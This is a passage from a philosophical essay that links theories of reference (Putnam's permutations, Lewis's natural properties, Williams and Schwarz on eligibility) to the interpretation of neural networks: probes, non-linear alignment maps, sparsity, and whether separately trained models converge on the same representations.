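More labeled examples help only if they include cases where some candidate referents are present and others are absent. A million photographs of wolves in snow would not have corrected the wolf classifier, but a few photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow might have.

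### Borrowing the labeller's reference

When someone labels a photograph "wolf", the word already refers to wolves, through whatever combination of history and intention reference requires. The probe is trained to predict that label. If we reinterpret the labeller's "wolf" as referring to the proxies of wolves, the labels and the probe's weights stay the same. The anchors therefore translate the direction into the labeller's language, which we take at face value, as Quine does with a background language.

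This is a defect if the aim is to show that the model has meanings of its own. In posing the symbol grounding problem in 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning independently of outside interpreters. A probe can't provide that kind of meaning. The labels used to train the wolf classifier helped to shape its "wolf" state, so they are part of that state's history. A researcher's probe usually comes later, and deleting it leaves the model unchanged. Luke also borrows the reference of "Peano" from other people, but he then uses the name, whereas the model doesn't use the probe's label.

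Borrowed reference is enough for most practical purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a car's network registers pedestrians needs an answer in the engineer's own language, and doesn't first have to settle what makes "pedestrian" refer to pedestrians. People also learn nearly all their words from others, so if borrowing disqualified a word from referring, few human words would refer.

The drawback of borrowing is that a probe can only look for concepts the labeller already has. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its standards of success differ so much from ours. A direction might track something for which nobody has a word, and a probe would then mislabel it with the nearest human concept. Even where human concepts fit, several may fit equally well. A wolf and its visible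 surface activate the same direction and go with the same labels, and changing the direction has the same effects whichever of them it stands for, though nearly everyone would say it stands for the wolf.

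## Lewis's natural properties as a limit on interpretation

Neither causal links nor labels explain why a direction would stand for the wolf and not for the wolf's surface. David Lewis thought part of the explanation could be that some things and classes are by their nature better suited than others for words to refer to, and that a correct interpretation favours them. He proposed this in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and again in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), where he credits the idea to the philosopher G. H. Merrill. It is now known as reference magnetism.

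### Better and worse candidates

Any collection of things forms a class, but the members of most classes have little in common. A property is natural to the degree that it marks an objective similarity, and the more natural it is, the more eligible it is as a referent. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by the green things and then the "grue" things, which on one definition are green before 2030 and blue after. Even the grue things have far more in common than the members of most classes. Objects also vary in eligibility. Lewis's example of a less eligible object is made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

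Merrill treated eligibility as all or nothing, while Lewis made it a matter of degree. On Lewis's proposal, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making total theory true and assigning eligible referents. "Grue" can still refer to an unnatural property, because no more natural property fits how people use the word. But a consistent theory can be false, because the only interpretations that make it true may assign referents that are too unnatural. Putnam's argument had seemed to rule out this kind of error.

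Lewis admits that the terms of this trade-off are vague, so he expects some indeterminacy to remain. He also thinks that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His proposal therefore does little to resolve Quine's 1960 example or the case of the wolf and its surface, though it is much more effective against Putnam's cherries example.

As a physicalist, Lewis held that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. But people had words for cats long before they had any for the properties of quarks, which seems to count against his view. His answer is that the right interpretation is the one that does best on naturalness and fit with use together, and nothing in the way people used their words fitted quarks. Cats are natural to a lesser degree, which depends on how long it would take to define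 them in terms of the properties of physics. That definition would be very long, but the definition of a random jumble would be far longer.

### The cost of a permutation

Putnam's permutation, which swaps Ajax the cat with Chad the cherry, shows how this works. Suppose we measure a definition by counting the logical connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", that it contains when written in the vocabulary of physics. Suppose also that singling out Ajax takes 200 connectives, singling out Chad takes 300, defining "cat" takes 1,000 and defining "cherry" takes 800. These numbers are invented and far too low, but only the comparison matters.

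| Word | Ordinary referent | Length | Permuted referent | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | 200 | Chad | 300 |
| "Chad" | Chad | 300 | Ajax | 200 |
| "Cat" | Cats | 1,000 | Cats other than Ajax, and Chad | 1,503 |
| "Cherry" | Cherries | 800 | Cherries other than Chad, and Ajax | 1,303 |
| Total | | 2,300 | | 3,306 |

The permuted definition of "cat" is "a cat and not Ajax, or Chad". It contains the definition of a cat, the definitions of both individuals, and three connectives. Swapping the names adds no length overall, because their definitions trade places, so the permuted interpretation is longer only because of its predicates. Both interpretations make the same sentences true, so even a small difference in length would be enough to choose between them.

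Quine's cosmic complements add less to each word's definition, because the same phrase works for every word. "Cat" would apply to the complement of a cat, so its definition would only need to add "the complement of" to the definition of a cat. Williams, in his paper on eligibility, notes more generally that we construct a permuted interpretation by changing the ordinary one. If the shortest definition of a predicate has *n* symbols, the only definition we have of its permuted counterpart has at least *n* + 1.

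He also notes that this isn't a guarantee, because nobody has proved that a permuted predicate can't have a shorter definition that bypasses the ordinary one. Where a structure has a symmetry, the definitions may be equally long. For example, the complex numbers *i* and −*i* are both square roots of −1, and exchanging them throughout arithmetic preserves all facts about addition and multiplication, so any definition of *i* in those terms fits −*i* equally well. Williams thinks we could accept indeterminacy in such cases, and in a universe that repeats itself in space.

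So eligibility counts against compensated relabelling but not always against automorphisms. With the digit classifier the reverse was true, and only the symmetries remained.

### Eligibility as simplicity

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, argues that eligibility follows from two things Lewis had other reasons to believe, and so is not just a device for defeating Putnam.

In 1975, Lewis held that a community's conventions determine what its sentences mean, and that the correct account of what its words mean is the best theory of those sentence meanings. Theories are judged on simplicity as well as accuracy, so Lewis worried that the meanings of words were no more objective than our taste in theories.

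The other concerns laws of nature. For Lewis, the laws are the general statements in the best summary of everything that happens, where the best summary is both simple and informative. But how simple a theory looks depends on the language it is written in. Take a complicated physical theory *T*, and let "F" apply to a thing just in case *T* is true. The sentence "Something is F" is very short, yet it contains as much information as the whole of *T*. To prevent this, Lewis compared theories only when they were written in a language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. In that language, "F" has to be replaced by its definition, which is as long as *T*.

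We can apply the same measure to a theory of what words refer to. Each clause of such a theory, such as "'cat' applies to cats", gets longer as the referent gets less natural. The total length of the clauses measures both the simplicity of the theory and the eligibility of the interpretation. If Williams is right, the correct interpretation is the simplest of those that fit the evidence equally well, as with laws of nature, and we don't need a special force that draws words to natural properties. This would also explain why linguists can find out what words mean by looking for simple theories.

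Physics may seem a strange standard of simplicity for linguistics. By that standard, general relativity might count as simpler than the equations of population ecology merely because animals take so long to describe in terms of particles. *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010) suggests in reply that scientists rarely have to choose between a theory in biology and one in physics. Two theories about animals need the same long definitions, so these cancel out, but they don't cancel out if one of the rival theories never mentions anything physical.

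### An interpretation in numbers

Williams constructs such a rival from the logician Leon Henkin's proof of the completeness theorem. Suppose the theory to be interpreted consists of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog".

1. Introduce a name for an example of each, so that Fido is a dog and Betsy is not.
2. Settle every other question that the language can express, in any way that avoids a contradiction.
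3. Let "Fido" refer to the number 0 and "Betsy" to the number 1, and let "dog" apply to 0 and nothing else.

Both sentences are now true, and the same method works for any consistent theory in this kind of language. Williams applies it to a total theory made up of platitudes, and assumes that the theory doesn't require infinitely many things to exist. We can then add a sentence stating how many things there are, and use that many numbers in the interpretation. Every predicate applies to a finite list of numbers, so we can write out the entire interpretation at some finite length *m*.

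The interpretation isn't a permutation of the ordinary one, so the comparison of *n* with *n* + 1 symbols no longer applies. The number *m* depends only on the platitudes, whereas the length of the ordinary interpretation also depends on what cats are made of. Suppose that the list of numbers takes 50 million connectives and the ordinary interpretation takes 10 million. Suppose also that a world is like ours down to the quarks, but its quarks consist of smaller particles, and those of still smaller ones. The most natural properties there are two levels further down. If each level triples the length of the definitions, the ordinary interpretation takes 90 million connectives, which is more than the list takes.

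People in that world would do and say everything we do, but their word "cat" would refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. He finds it incredible that particles far too small to affect anyone's use of language could change what words refer to. Nobody knows how long the definitions are in our own world, so we couldn't be sure that our words don't refer to numbers too. Unlike Putnam's argument, which threatened to leave reference unsettled, this result would make words refer definitely to the wrong things.

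The logician Timothy Bays raised a difficulty when Williams presented the paper. The construction needs a total theory that could be true if only finitely many things existed, but carrying it out relies on arithmetic, which requires infinitely many numbers. Williams concedes that nobody may be able to apply the argument to their own language, because a theory that includes arithmetic requires infinitely many things, and without arithmetic they can't carry out the construction. But someone who accepts arithmetic could still apply the argument to a person who has no opinion about numbers. This seems a good enough reply, because a general theory of reference has to give sensible results for that person too.

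A causal constraint would rule out the numbers as referents, but Lewis couldn't easily use one. He preferred causal descriptivism, which puts causes into the descriptions that speakers associate with their words, and the arithmetical interpretation can make those descriptions true too. Someone who accepts a genuine causal constraint can rule out the numbers and then use naturalness for the choices that causes leave open.

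Another way to avoid the problem is to require, as Nimtz does, that sentences have the right truth values in every possible situation. To interpret "It's raining" using numbers, the interpreter would also have to specify in which situations each number falls under "rainy", and it is hard to see how to do this without mentioning rain. The arithmetical interpretation would then need much of the physical vocabulary it was supposed to do without. Williams thinks a similar problem might arise even with this requirement, but his argument as it stands applies to global descriptivism.

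### Whether Lewis held the view

Lewis may never have believed this version. Schwarz (2014), in *Against magnetism*, finds no evidence that he did, and finds good reasons to reject it in Lewis's account of language. Lewis usually explained meaning by conventions, such as the one by which people say "It's raining" only when they think it is raining, and expect the same of one another. Global descriptivism gives these conventions no role, with or without a preference for natural referents.

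*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz, 2006) gives two examples of how this approach can fail. In the first, a community has a useful language with just three sentences, about rain, snow and sunshine. Its total theory might be the single sentence "It's snowing", and far too many interpretations would make that true. In the second, someone defines a new word, "poiu", as applying to the number 7 and to the members of the Bush administration. The members of the administration form a more natural class on their own, so "poiu" might mean only them without anyone ever finding out.

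Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, reply that Lewis's two accounts fit together, with conventions determining the truth conditions of sentences and naturalness then determining the referents of words. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, accepts that one could hold this combined view but denies that Lewis holds it in "Putnam's Paradox". Putnam had claimed that our total theory couldn't be false, and Lewis used naturalness to show that some of its sentences could be. If conventions had already fixed the truth conditions, naturalness wouldn't be needed to show this.

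Schwarz makes the stronger historical case. In both papers, Lewis warns that it would be better to start with thought than with language. When he turned to thought, he used naturalness to explain why someone who orders mushroom soup wants soup, and not soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. On this account, naturalness would affect the meanings of words only indirectly. But Schwarz also cites a 1993 footnote in which Lewis says that the more eligible referent "wins by default" if we do nothing to favour a less eligible one. That sounds like a direct preference about what words refer to, and Schwarz calls it the strongest evidence against his own reading.

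Whether or not Lewis held it, the combined view is better than the one Schwarz attacks. Conventions can give the weather sentences their meanings without help from a larger theory. They also rule out an interpretation of "poiu" that leaves out the number 7, because it gives "7 is poiu" the wrong truth condition. Permuted interpretations, however, get all the truth conditions right, so naturalness can still decide between them and the ordinary interpretation.

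### How strong the pull is

Schwarz sees no point in this last step. He writes that one could just as well stipulate that the right interpretation is the one with the second-most natural referents, or the least natural. A related objection is that some properties are natural but don't attract reference. If speakers clearly use "poiu" to include the number 7, it includes the number 7, however natural the alternative is. The same seems to hold for any other word with a definite use. But if naturalness never overrides use, its pull on reference must be weaker than any amount one could name, and the best explanation may be that it has no pull.

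Defenders of magnetism can point to cases where naturalness seems to determine what a word refers to even when use conflicts with it. People once believed that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer, and relativity showed that it does. We say they were wrong about simultaneity, rather than looking for some contrived relation that would make their beliefs true. Similarly, if people used to call whales fish, we might say that "fish" had always referred to a biological kind that excludes whales. Schwarz has a simpler explanation, which is that speakers perhaps already intended "fish" to apply to whatever shares the underlying nature of certain examples. Nobody has such an intention about "bachelor", and no discovery about the hidden nature of bachelors could show that an unmarried man isn't one.

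These cases therefore don't show that naturalness has a strong effect on reference. But even a weak effect would let magnetism answer Putnam, because any preference for natural properties is enough to break a tie between interpretations that fit use equally well. No observation of how people use sentences could confirm such a preference, so the case for it has to rest on general grounds, such as Williams's claim that we should choose between theories of meaning by their simplicity, as we do with other theories.

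### The choice of natural properties

All of this assumes that some classes are objectively more natural than others. Williams notes that the empiricist philosopher Bas van Fraassen disputes this whole framework. An empiricist, who treats experience as our source of information about the world, can accept everything we observe about cats and cherries without granting that one way of sorting them is objectively more natural than another. On this view, Lewis answers Putnam by adding a metaphysical assumption that someone impressed by Putnam's argument is free to reject.

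Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are special, and that anyone who takes physics at face value should accept this. He added that the assumption doesn't require a belief in universals, since a basic notion of objective resemblance might be enough. This won't persuade van Fraassen, who doesn't take physics at face value in the relevant sense. But Putnam's argument was supposed to show that realism defeats itself, so realists may use any part of realism to answer it. Lewis wrote that "realism needs realism", accepting that his defense of realism depends on a realist assumption.

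Even a realist has to explain why these properties matter for reference. Williams imagines two theorists. Sandy measures naturalness by the properties of physics, while Cate measures it by their counterparts under some permutation. Both prefer simple interpretations, but Cate's assigns permuted referents to all our words. Sandy and Cate still agree about the truth conditions of every sentence. Following Hartry Field, Williams suggests that if only these truth conditions matter for explaining what people do, the choice between Sandy and Cate is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

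Some conventions are still better than others. Cate's theory seems needlessly complicated, like a rule that made everyone change sides at midday. It also implies that people think about the world in a roundabout way. When someone says that a ball fell because it was pushed, Cate takes them to be talking about the ball's counterpart. But these criticisms rely on a measure of simplicity that favours Sandy from the start. Williams draws on the philosopher Ted Sider's argument that we should aim to believe the truth in terms that match the world's own structure. If Sider is right, there is a reason to prefer Sandy's theory to Cate's. His claim is also a further realist assumption, which an empiricist would reject too.

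### Three repairs

Even if Sandy is right, nobody knows how to define shoes or string in terms of particles, and the arithmetical interpretation is a problem for any theory that depends on such definitions. Williams considers three ways to change the proposal.

**Macronaturalism** allows perfectly natural properties in biology, geology and other sciences of larger things. If being a cat is perfectly natural, adding layers of particles below it can't lengthen its definition. Shoes and string would still need definitions, though shorter ones. But this means changing one's picture of the whole world to solve a problem about language. It's also hard to decide which sciences to include. If biology has perfectly natural properties, psychology and linguistics might have them too, and one of them might be reference, which Lewis had hoped to explain in other terms.

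**Comparative naturalism** gives up the definitions and treats "more natural than" as basic. The difficulty is that an interpretation assigns referents to many words at once, and a ranking of properties doesn't always yield a ranking of interpretations. Williams gives an example with three interpretations, A, B and C, of three words:

| Word | Most natural referent | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
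| "Rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "Tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "Human" | C's | A's | B's |

A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Majority votes can form a cycle in the same way. A ranking alone gives no numbers to add, whereas the lengths of definitions could be added up and the totals compared.

**Parochial eligibility** keeps the definitions but changes the language they are written in. In English, "cat" takes one word, and its permuted counterpart still takes more. Extra layers of particles don't favor the arithmetical interpretation, because the ordinary interpretation no longer mentions particles. This version also needs no privileged classes in nature, so an empiricist could accept it.

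The theory gives up independence from the interpreter. Suppose that speakers of another language use a colour word for a range of shades slightly bluer than green. Describing that range in English would take many words, so the theory would favour "green" as the meaning, although the speakers' use shows otherwise. It does even worse with creatures in an alien environment, because we have no words for most of their topics. Probes are limited by the interpreter's vocabulary in the same way.

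Plain English also contains words such as "refers", so using it to explain reference would be circular. It also contains "that", which a speaker can use to pick out a permuted property in a single word. Williams therefore proposes to improve English first, by removing words about meaning, adding words for neighbouring shades and other similar properties, and dropping confused terms. These changes restore some of what Lewis wanted. For example, physicists now distinguish an object's rest mass from a quantity that increases with its speed, but Newton used "mass" without separating them. If the improved language, of these two quantities, keeps a word only for rest mass, the theory can explain why Newton was talking about rest mass.

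The choice of language for measuring simplicity remains somewhat arbitrary. The English of 2000 has the word "spork" and the English of 1900 doesn't, and no deep fact makes one of them the right standard. Nor could Williams easily convince a critic who measures simplicity by a permuted English. He accepts this, but points out that it doesn't make reference inscrutable, because once we have chosen a language, "cat" refers to cats and not to their counterparts. Williams thinks a list of favoured English words may be an adequate foundation for facts about reference if those facts only help to work out what whole sentences mean, but a poor one if they explain something in their own right.

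## Linearity, sparsity and simplicity as limits on reading a network

Researchers who interpret neural networks also have to choose between rival interpretations, and they usually prefer the simpler one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that if researchers drop this preference and translate a network's internal vectors in any way they like, they can match almost any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it.

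### Matching a network to an algorithm

The result is about causal abstraction, a standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. The network implements it if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate variables affects the answer in the same way as changing the corresponding part of the network.

For example, a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. Its only intermediate variable is the giver's position.

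To test the model, researchers choose an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the vector at some layer into a new list of numbers. They assign part of this list to the variable. They run the model on the mango sentence and on a second sentence, in which the giver comes first. They copy the assigned part of the second sentence's list into the mango sentence's list, use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into a vector, and let the model finish. With the same change to its variable, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same output.

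Sutter and colleagues prove that some φ gives perfect agreement for any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as it is for finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and coordinates to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
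- The network solves the task.

The proof turns φ into a lookup table that supplies the answers, leaving the model only to output them. Because different sentences have different vectors, we can choose φ so that every number in the new list identifies the whole sentence. Whichever number we assign to the variable then encodes the giver's position, along with everything else about the sentence. After a swap, the list contains numbers from two different sentences, which never happens when the model reads a single sentence. We can therefore define φ⁻¹ freely for these mixed lists, and we map each one to a vector that makes the model give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough spare vectors, because a small enough change to a vector leaves the answer the same.

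### Three kinds of map

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with trained alignment maps. They compared the identity map, which leaves the vector unchanged and only selects coordinates, with orthogonal maps and with non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks.

A small network judged with more than 99 per cent accuracy whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs held equal vectors or both held unequal ones. The identity map generally did worst at matching the network to an algorithm that checks each pair separately. Orthogonal maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two checks separate there. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect agreement at every layer, so they showed no such change. They even reached more than 80 per cent agreement on a network with random weights.

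They failed on another algorithm, whose variable is a copy of the first vector. Agreement stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. On its own training examples, the map reached no more than 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million of them, but 99 per cent when there were 1,000. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map of a given size can learn it.

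For the task with names, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and they reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map gave almost perfect agreement at every stage of training. The accuracy of orthogonal maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

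The theorem applies only to models that can do the task, so it doesn't cover the results for models that can't. Those results also depend on the choice of test. The test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and orthogonal maps did reasonably well. Requiring a map to work on new names therefore excludes some empty matches without assuming that anything is linear.

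### A network with enough states

The map φ has the same role here as an interpretation has in Putnam's argument. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, while the choice of which numbers count as the variable changes. But Putnam's permutation starts from an interpretation that already makes the theory true, whereas this proof constructs a match without starting from an existing one. The proof is closer to Newman's objection to the claim that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure. If all we know is that *some* map aligns a network with an algorithm, we know only that the network solves the task and has enough distinct states.

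Here too, the claim becomes informative once researchers say in advance which maps they will accept. They still face the dilemma in the paper's title, because a narrow class of maps may miss information that the network uses, and a wide one will let them find whatever they are looking for.

The theorem is about which algorithm a network runs, and a model could run the same algorithm for names no matter whom "Juana" refers to. The theorem still matters for reference, because a label such as "the giver's position" is justified only if some part of the network has that role. Limiting which maps are allowed might therefore narrow the interpretations of a network, as Lewis wanted naturalness to narrow the interpretations of words. Linearity, sparsity and simplicity are candidates, and we can ask whether each reflects the network, the world or only what researchers find convenient.

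### Linear maps

A linear map can't be a lookup table of this kind. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, its effect on 1,000 independent vectors determines its effect on all the others, so its output can't be chosen separately for each mixed list. But requiring linearity still allows every rotation, so it doesn't determine which axes to use or what to name them.

Part of the case for linearity rests on how networks work, not on anyone's taste. A language model's last step uses a dot product. In earlier layers, each attention head starts by multiplying its normalized input by matrices, so the next step can easily pick up a concept that varies along a line. This evidence isn't decisive, because several layers together can also extract information that lies along a curve.

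Linear comparisons can also distinguish algorithms when we already know which one each network uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each procedure they made 100 networks and measured how well linear maps connect the networks' vectors. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, where 1 means the comparison can't tell two procedures apart. The method can therefore show that two networks work alike, but not what either is doing.

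Some findings don't fit the simplest version of linearity. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some researchers reply that linearity only requires concepts to add and scale in the right way, and that a concept may occupy several dimensions. This amendment seems reasonable, but it makes "direction" the wrong word for such concepts. Arguments for linearity also risk circularity, since a method that considers only linear maps can't test whether a network represents its concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results incline them towards linearity but that they can't formally justify this.

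### Sparsity and independence

We need another criterion to choose among the rotations. Suppose a network represents two concepts along perpendicular axes, and any one text involves at most one of them. A text that involves one concept then has the vector (1, 0) or (0, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each of these vectors has two non-zero coordinates with absolute values of about 0.71, and the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41. A typical sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on this sum, which favours the original axes.

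The sparsity penalty doesn't change if we swap the axes or reverse their signs. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive activity, which fixes the signs but not the order or names of the axes.

A sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong axes. Suppose one direction stands for wolves and a perpendicular one for snow, and the two always occur together. Separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "wolf in snow" feature incurs 1.41. When wolves sometimes appear without snow, an autoencoder with spare features can still lower the penalty by adding a third feature for the combination, even if the network never uses the combination as a unit. The features therefore depend on the texts the researchers supply and on how many features they allow.

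A better argument for sparsity than tidiness is that any one text mentions only a few of the many things in the world. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this kind of sparsity lets small artificial networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. If large networks do the same, then sparsity in the world has shaped them, and looking for sparse features is a way to recover what they learned in training. But an autoencoder will produce sparse features from vectors of almost any origin, so finding them is weak evidence that a network stores concepts this way.

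Statistical independence is another way to choose axes. Let two independent concepts u and v each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. In every case, exactly one of these is zero, so knowing one gives information about the other. Only the original axes, in either order and with either sign, give independent coordinates.

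The method fails for variables with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Two independent Gaussian variables with the same spread form a round cloud, and every rotation of the cloud gives coordinates that are just as independent. If non-linear maps are allowed, independence alone never identifies concepts that vary continuously. We can stretch each variable into a bell shape, then turn each point of the cloud about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This mixes the concepts but leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged, so the new coordinates are still independent.

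The assumption that concepts are independent is a claim about the world, and it is often false. For example, wolves live where it snows, and kitchens contain sinks. If researchers impose independence on concepts like these, the axes they find may not match any concept that the network or people use.

### Short descriptions

A more general proposal is to prefer the shortest description, counting the bits needed both to specify a map and to correct its errors. Voita and Titov applied this idea to probes in 2020. According to Sutter and colleagues, it was one of several answers to an old, unresolved dispute about how complex a probe may be.

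A lookup table with infinitely many entries can still have a short description, because a short program can generate it. The program finds the sentence that a vector came from, runs the algorithm, and searches for an unused vector that makes the network print the result. It might take up a few kilobytes, however many sentences there are. In their experiments with names, Sutter and colleagues assigned half of the model's dimensions to the variable. Picking out half of a space with 1,000 dimensions takes 250,000 numbers, or about 500 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Measured by program length, the empty map given by the lookup table can therefore be much simpler than the linear one.

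We could exclude it by limiting how long the program may run, or by counting numerical parameters instead of lines of code. Both rules are sensible, but they are choices about how to measure simplicity, like the choice of language for measuring Lewis's eligibility. No such measure can determine which labels are correct either, because attaching them the wrong way round takes no more bits than attaching them correctly.

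Compression is still more than a convenience, because once we have chosen a language, it isn't up to us whether a network's behaviour has a short description in it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the structures that linguists have found "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, and hold that these patterns have helped to explain both brains and language models. This is a good account of explanation, but it is a poor way to select a single referent, since one network may have several short descriptions that divide it up differently, and on this view all of them could be real.

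### Convergence across networks

The choice of representation would look less arbitrary if separately trained networks consistently learned the same one. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were closest in an image model, did the same for its caption in a language model, and counted how many of the ten were in both lists. They found that this overlap rises as language models improve. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one pair of models in *Back into Plato's Cave* and found an overlap of 13.5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent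 by chance.

Three groups disputed the extent of this convergence in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some scores rise with a model's size because wider vectors look more alike by chance and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times, found the score τ that chance alone would rarely exceed, and replaced each raw score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ.

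Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' whole tables of similarities. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured the overlap of nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

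Koepke and colleagues doubted that models agree closely even on neighbours. With few pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour only because there is nothing better. When the set grew to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. A picture of a car might now have neighbours that show cars in the same pose, while its caption's neighbours mention the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable only if the number of neighbours compared grew with the set, so the models seem to share broad categories but not fine detail.

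Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, answered both groups. They argued against Gröger and colleagues that the correction can itself remove a trend. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, the corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.25, which reverses their order. In one family of models, the correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

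On the larger picture sets, they replied that the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are far closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the two tests compare the models at different scales. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the set grew. The drop between images and text therefore shows a real difference in detail. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates shared relations from shared distances, and finds agreement in a tree that links all the items with the least total distance. Shi and colleagues showed that about 88 per cent of the links shared by such trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this finding adds little to the earlier evidence. No one in the dispute denies that image and text models share some coarse structure, without which the unpaired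 matching of Schnaus and colleagues would be hard to explain.

Convergence can show that a structure isn't peculiar to one network, but researchers need another constraint to divide it into concepts. A table of similarities stays the same if we rotate or reflect all the vectors, so even perfect agreement between two tables doesn't favour any direction over another. Agreement on neighbours leaves more open, because many ways of stretching and bending the space also keep the same neighbours.

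### The world or the training data

The argument for taking convergence seriously resembles an old one for scientific realism. If investigators with different methods and instruments keep reaching the same result, the most likely explanation is that they have found something real. Networks trained on pixels and networks trained on words have little in common apart from the world the pixels and words are about. If both group cats together and apart from cherries, this is some evidence that cats form an objective group, which an empiricist would otherwise have no reason to accept. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but still asks what the networks are converging towards.

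The rival explanation is that the networks share their designs and much of their data. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the opposite was true. The trained models were much more alike in the layers that encode a problem (0.875) than in those that produce the answer (0.274). Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of processing input but not ways of reasoning.

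The comparison with random models shows that a high score needn't be the result of learning. Shuffling the problems wouldn't remove the effect, because similar texts get similar vectors even in a random network. But the comparison doesn't show that whatever trained models share comes from their design, since a trained pair and a random pair can be similar for different reasons. The scores are also uncorrected. Each came from about 200 problems and vectors with more than a thousand coordinates, and Gröger and colleagues found large chance similarities under such conditions.

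Shared design is a poor explanation of why networks represent images and captions similarly, and shared data is a better one. People decide what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, so two networks could agree because both absorbed human habits of sorting things. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals whose perceptual worlds may overlap only partly, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that senses echoes. Agreement between networks trained on measurements that nobody had selected or described would be stronger evidence for objective groups. The coarse agreement found so far between images and text could come from either objective groups or human habits.

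Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even complete convergence wouldn't show what the shared states stand for. Two classifiers that both respond to snow would agree perfectly, and both would be wrong about huskies. Landau and Keren suggest that the chance similarities found by Gröger and colleagues are a practical case of this problem, but the two differ because shuffling the data can expose a chance similarity, whereas snow and wolves do appear together in the photographs. Landau and Keren recommend studying what each state does for the system that uses it, which adds a causal constraint to the structural one.

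### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2021, gives a reason to expect convergence. According to the hypothesis, a small summary of most physical systems contains everything about them that matters far away. For example, a balloon's effects on the other side of a room depend on the temperature, pressure and volume of its gas, and hardly at all on the position of each molecule. Wentworth also proposed that many kinds of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.

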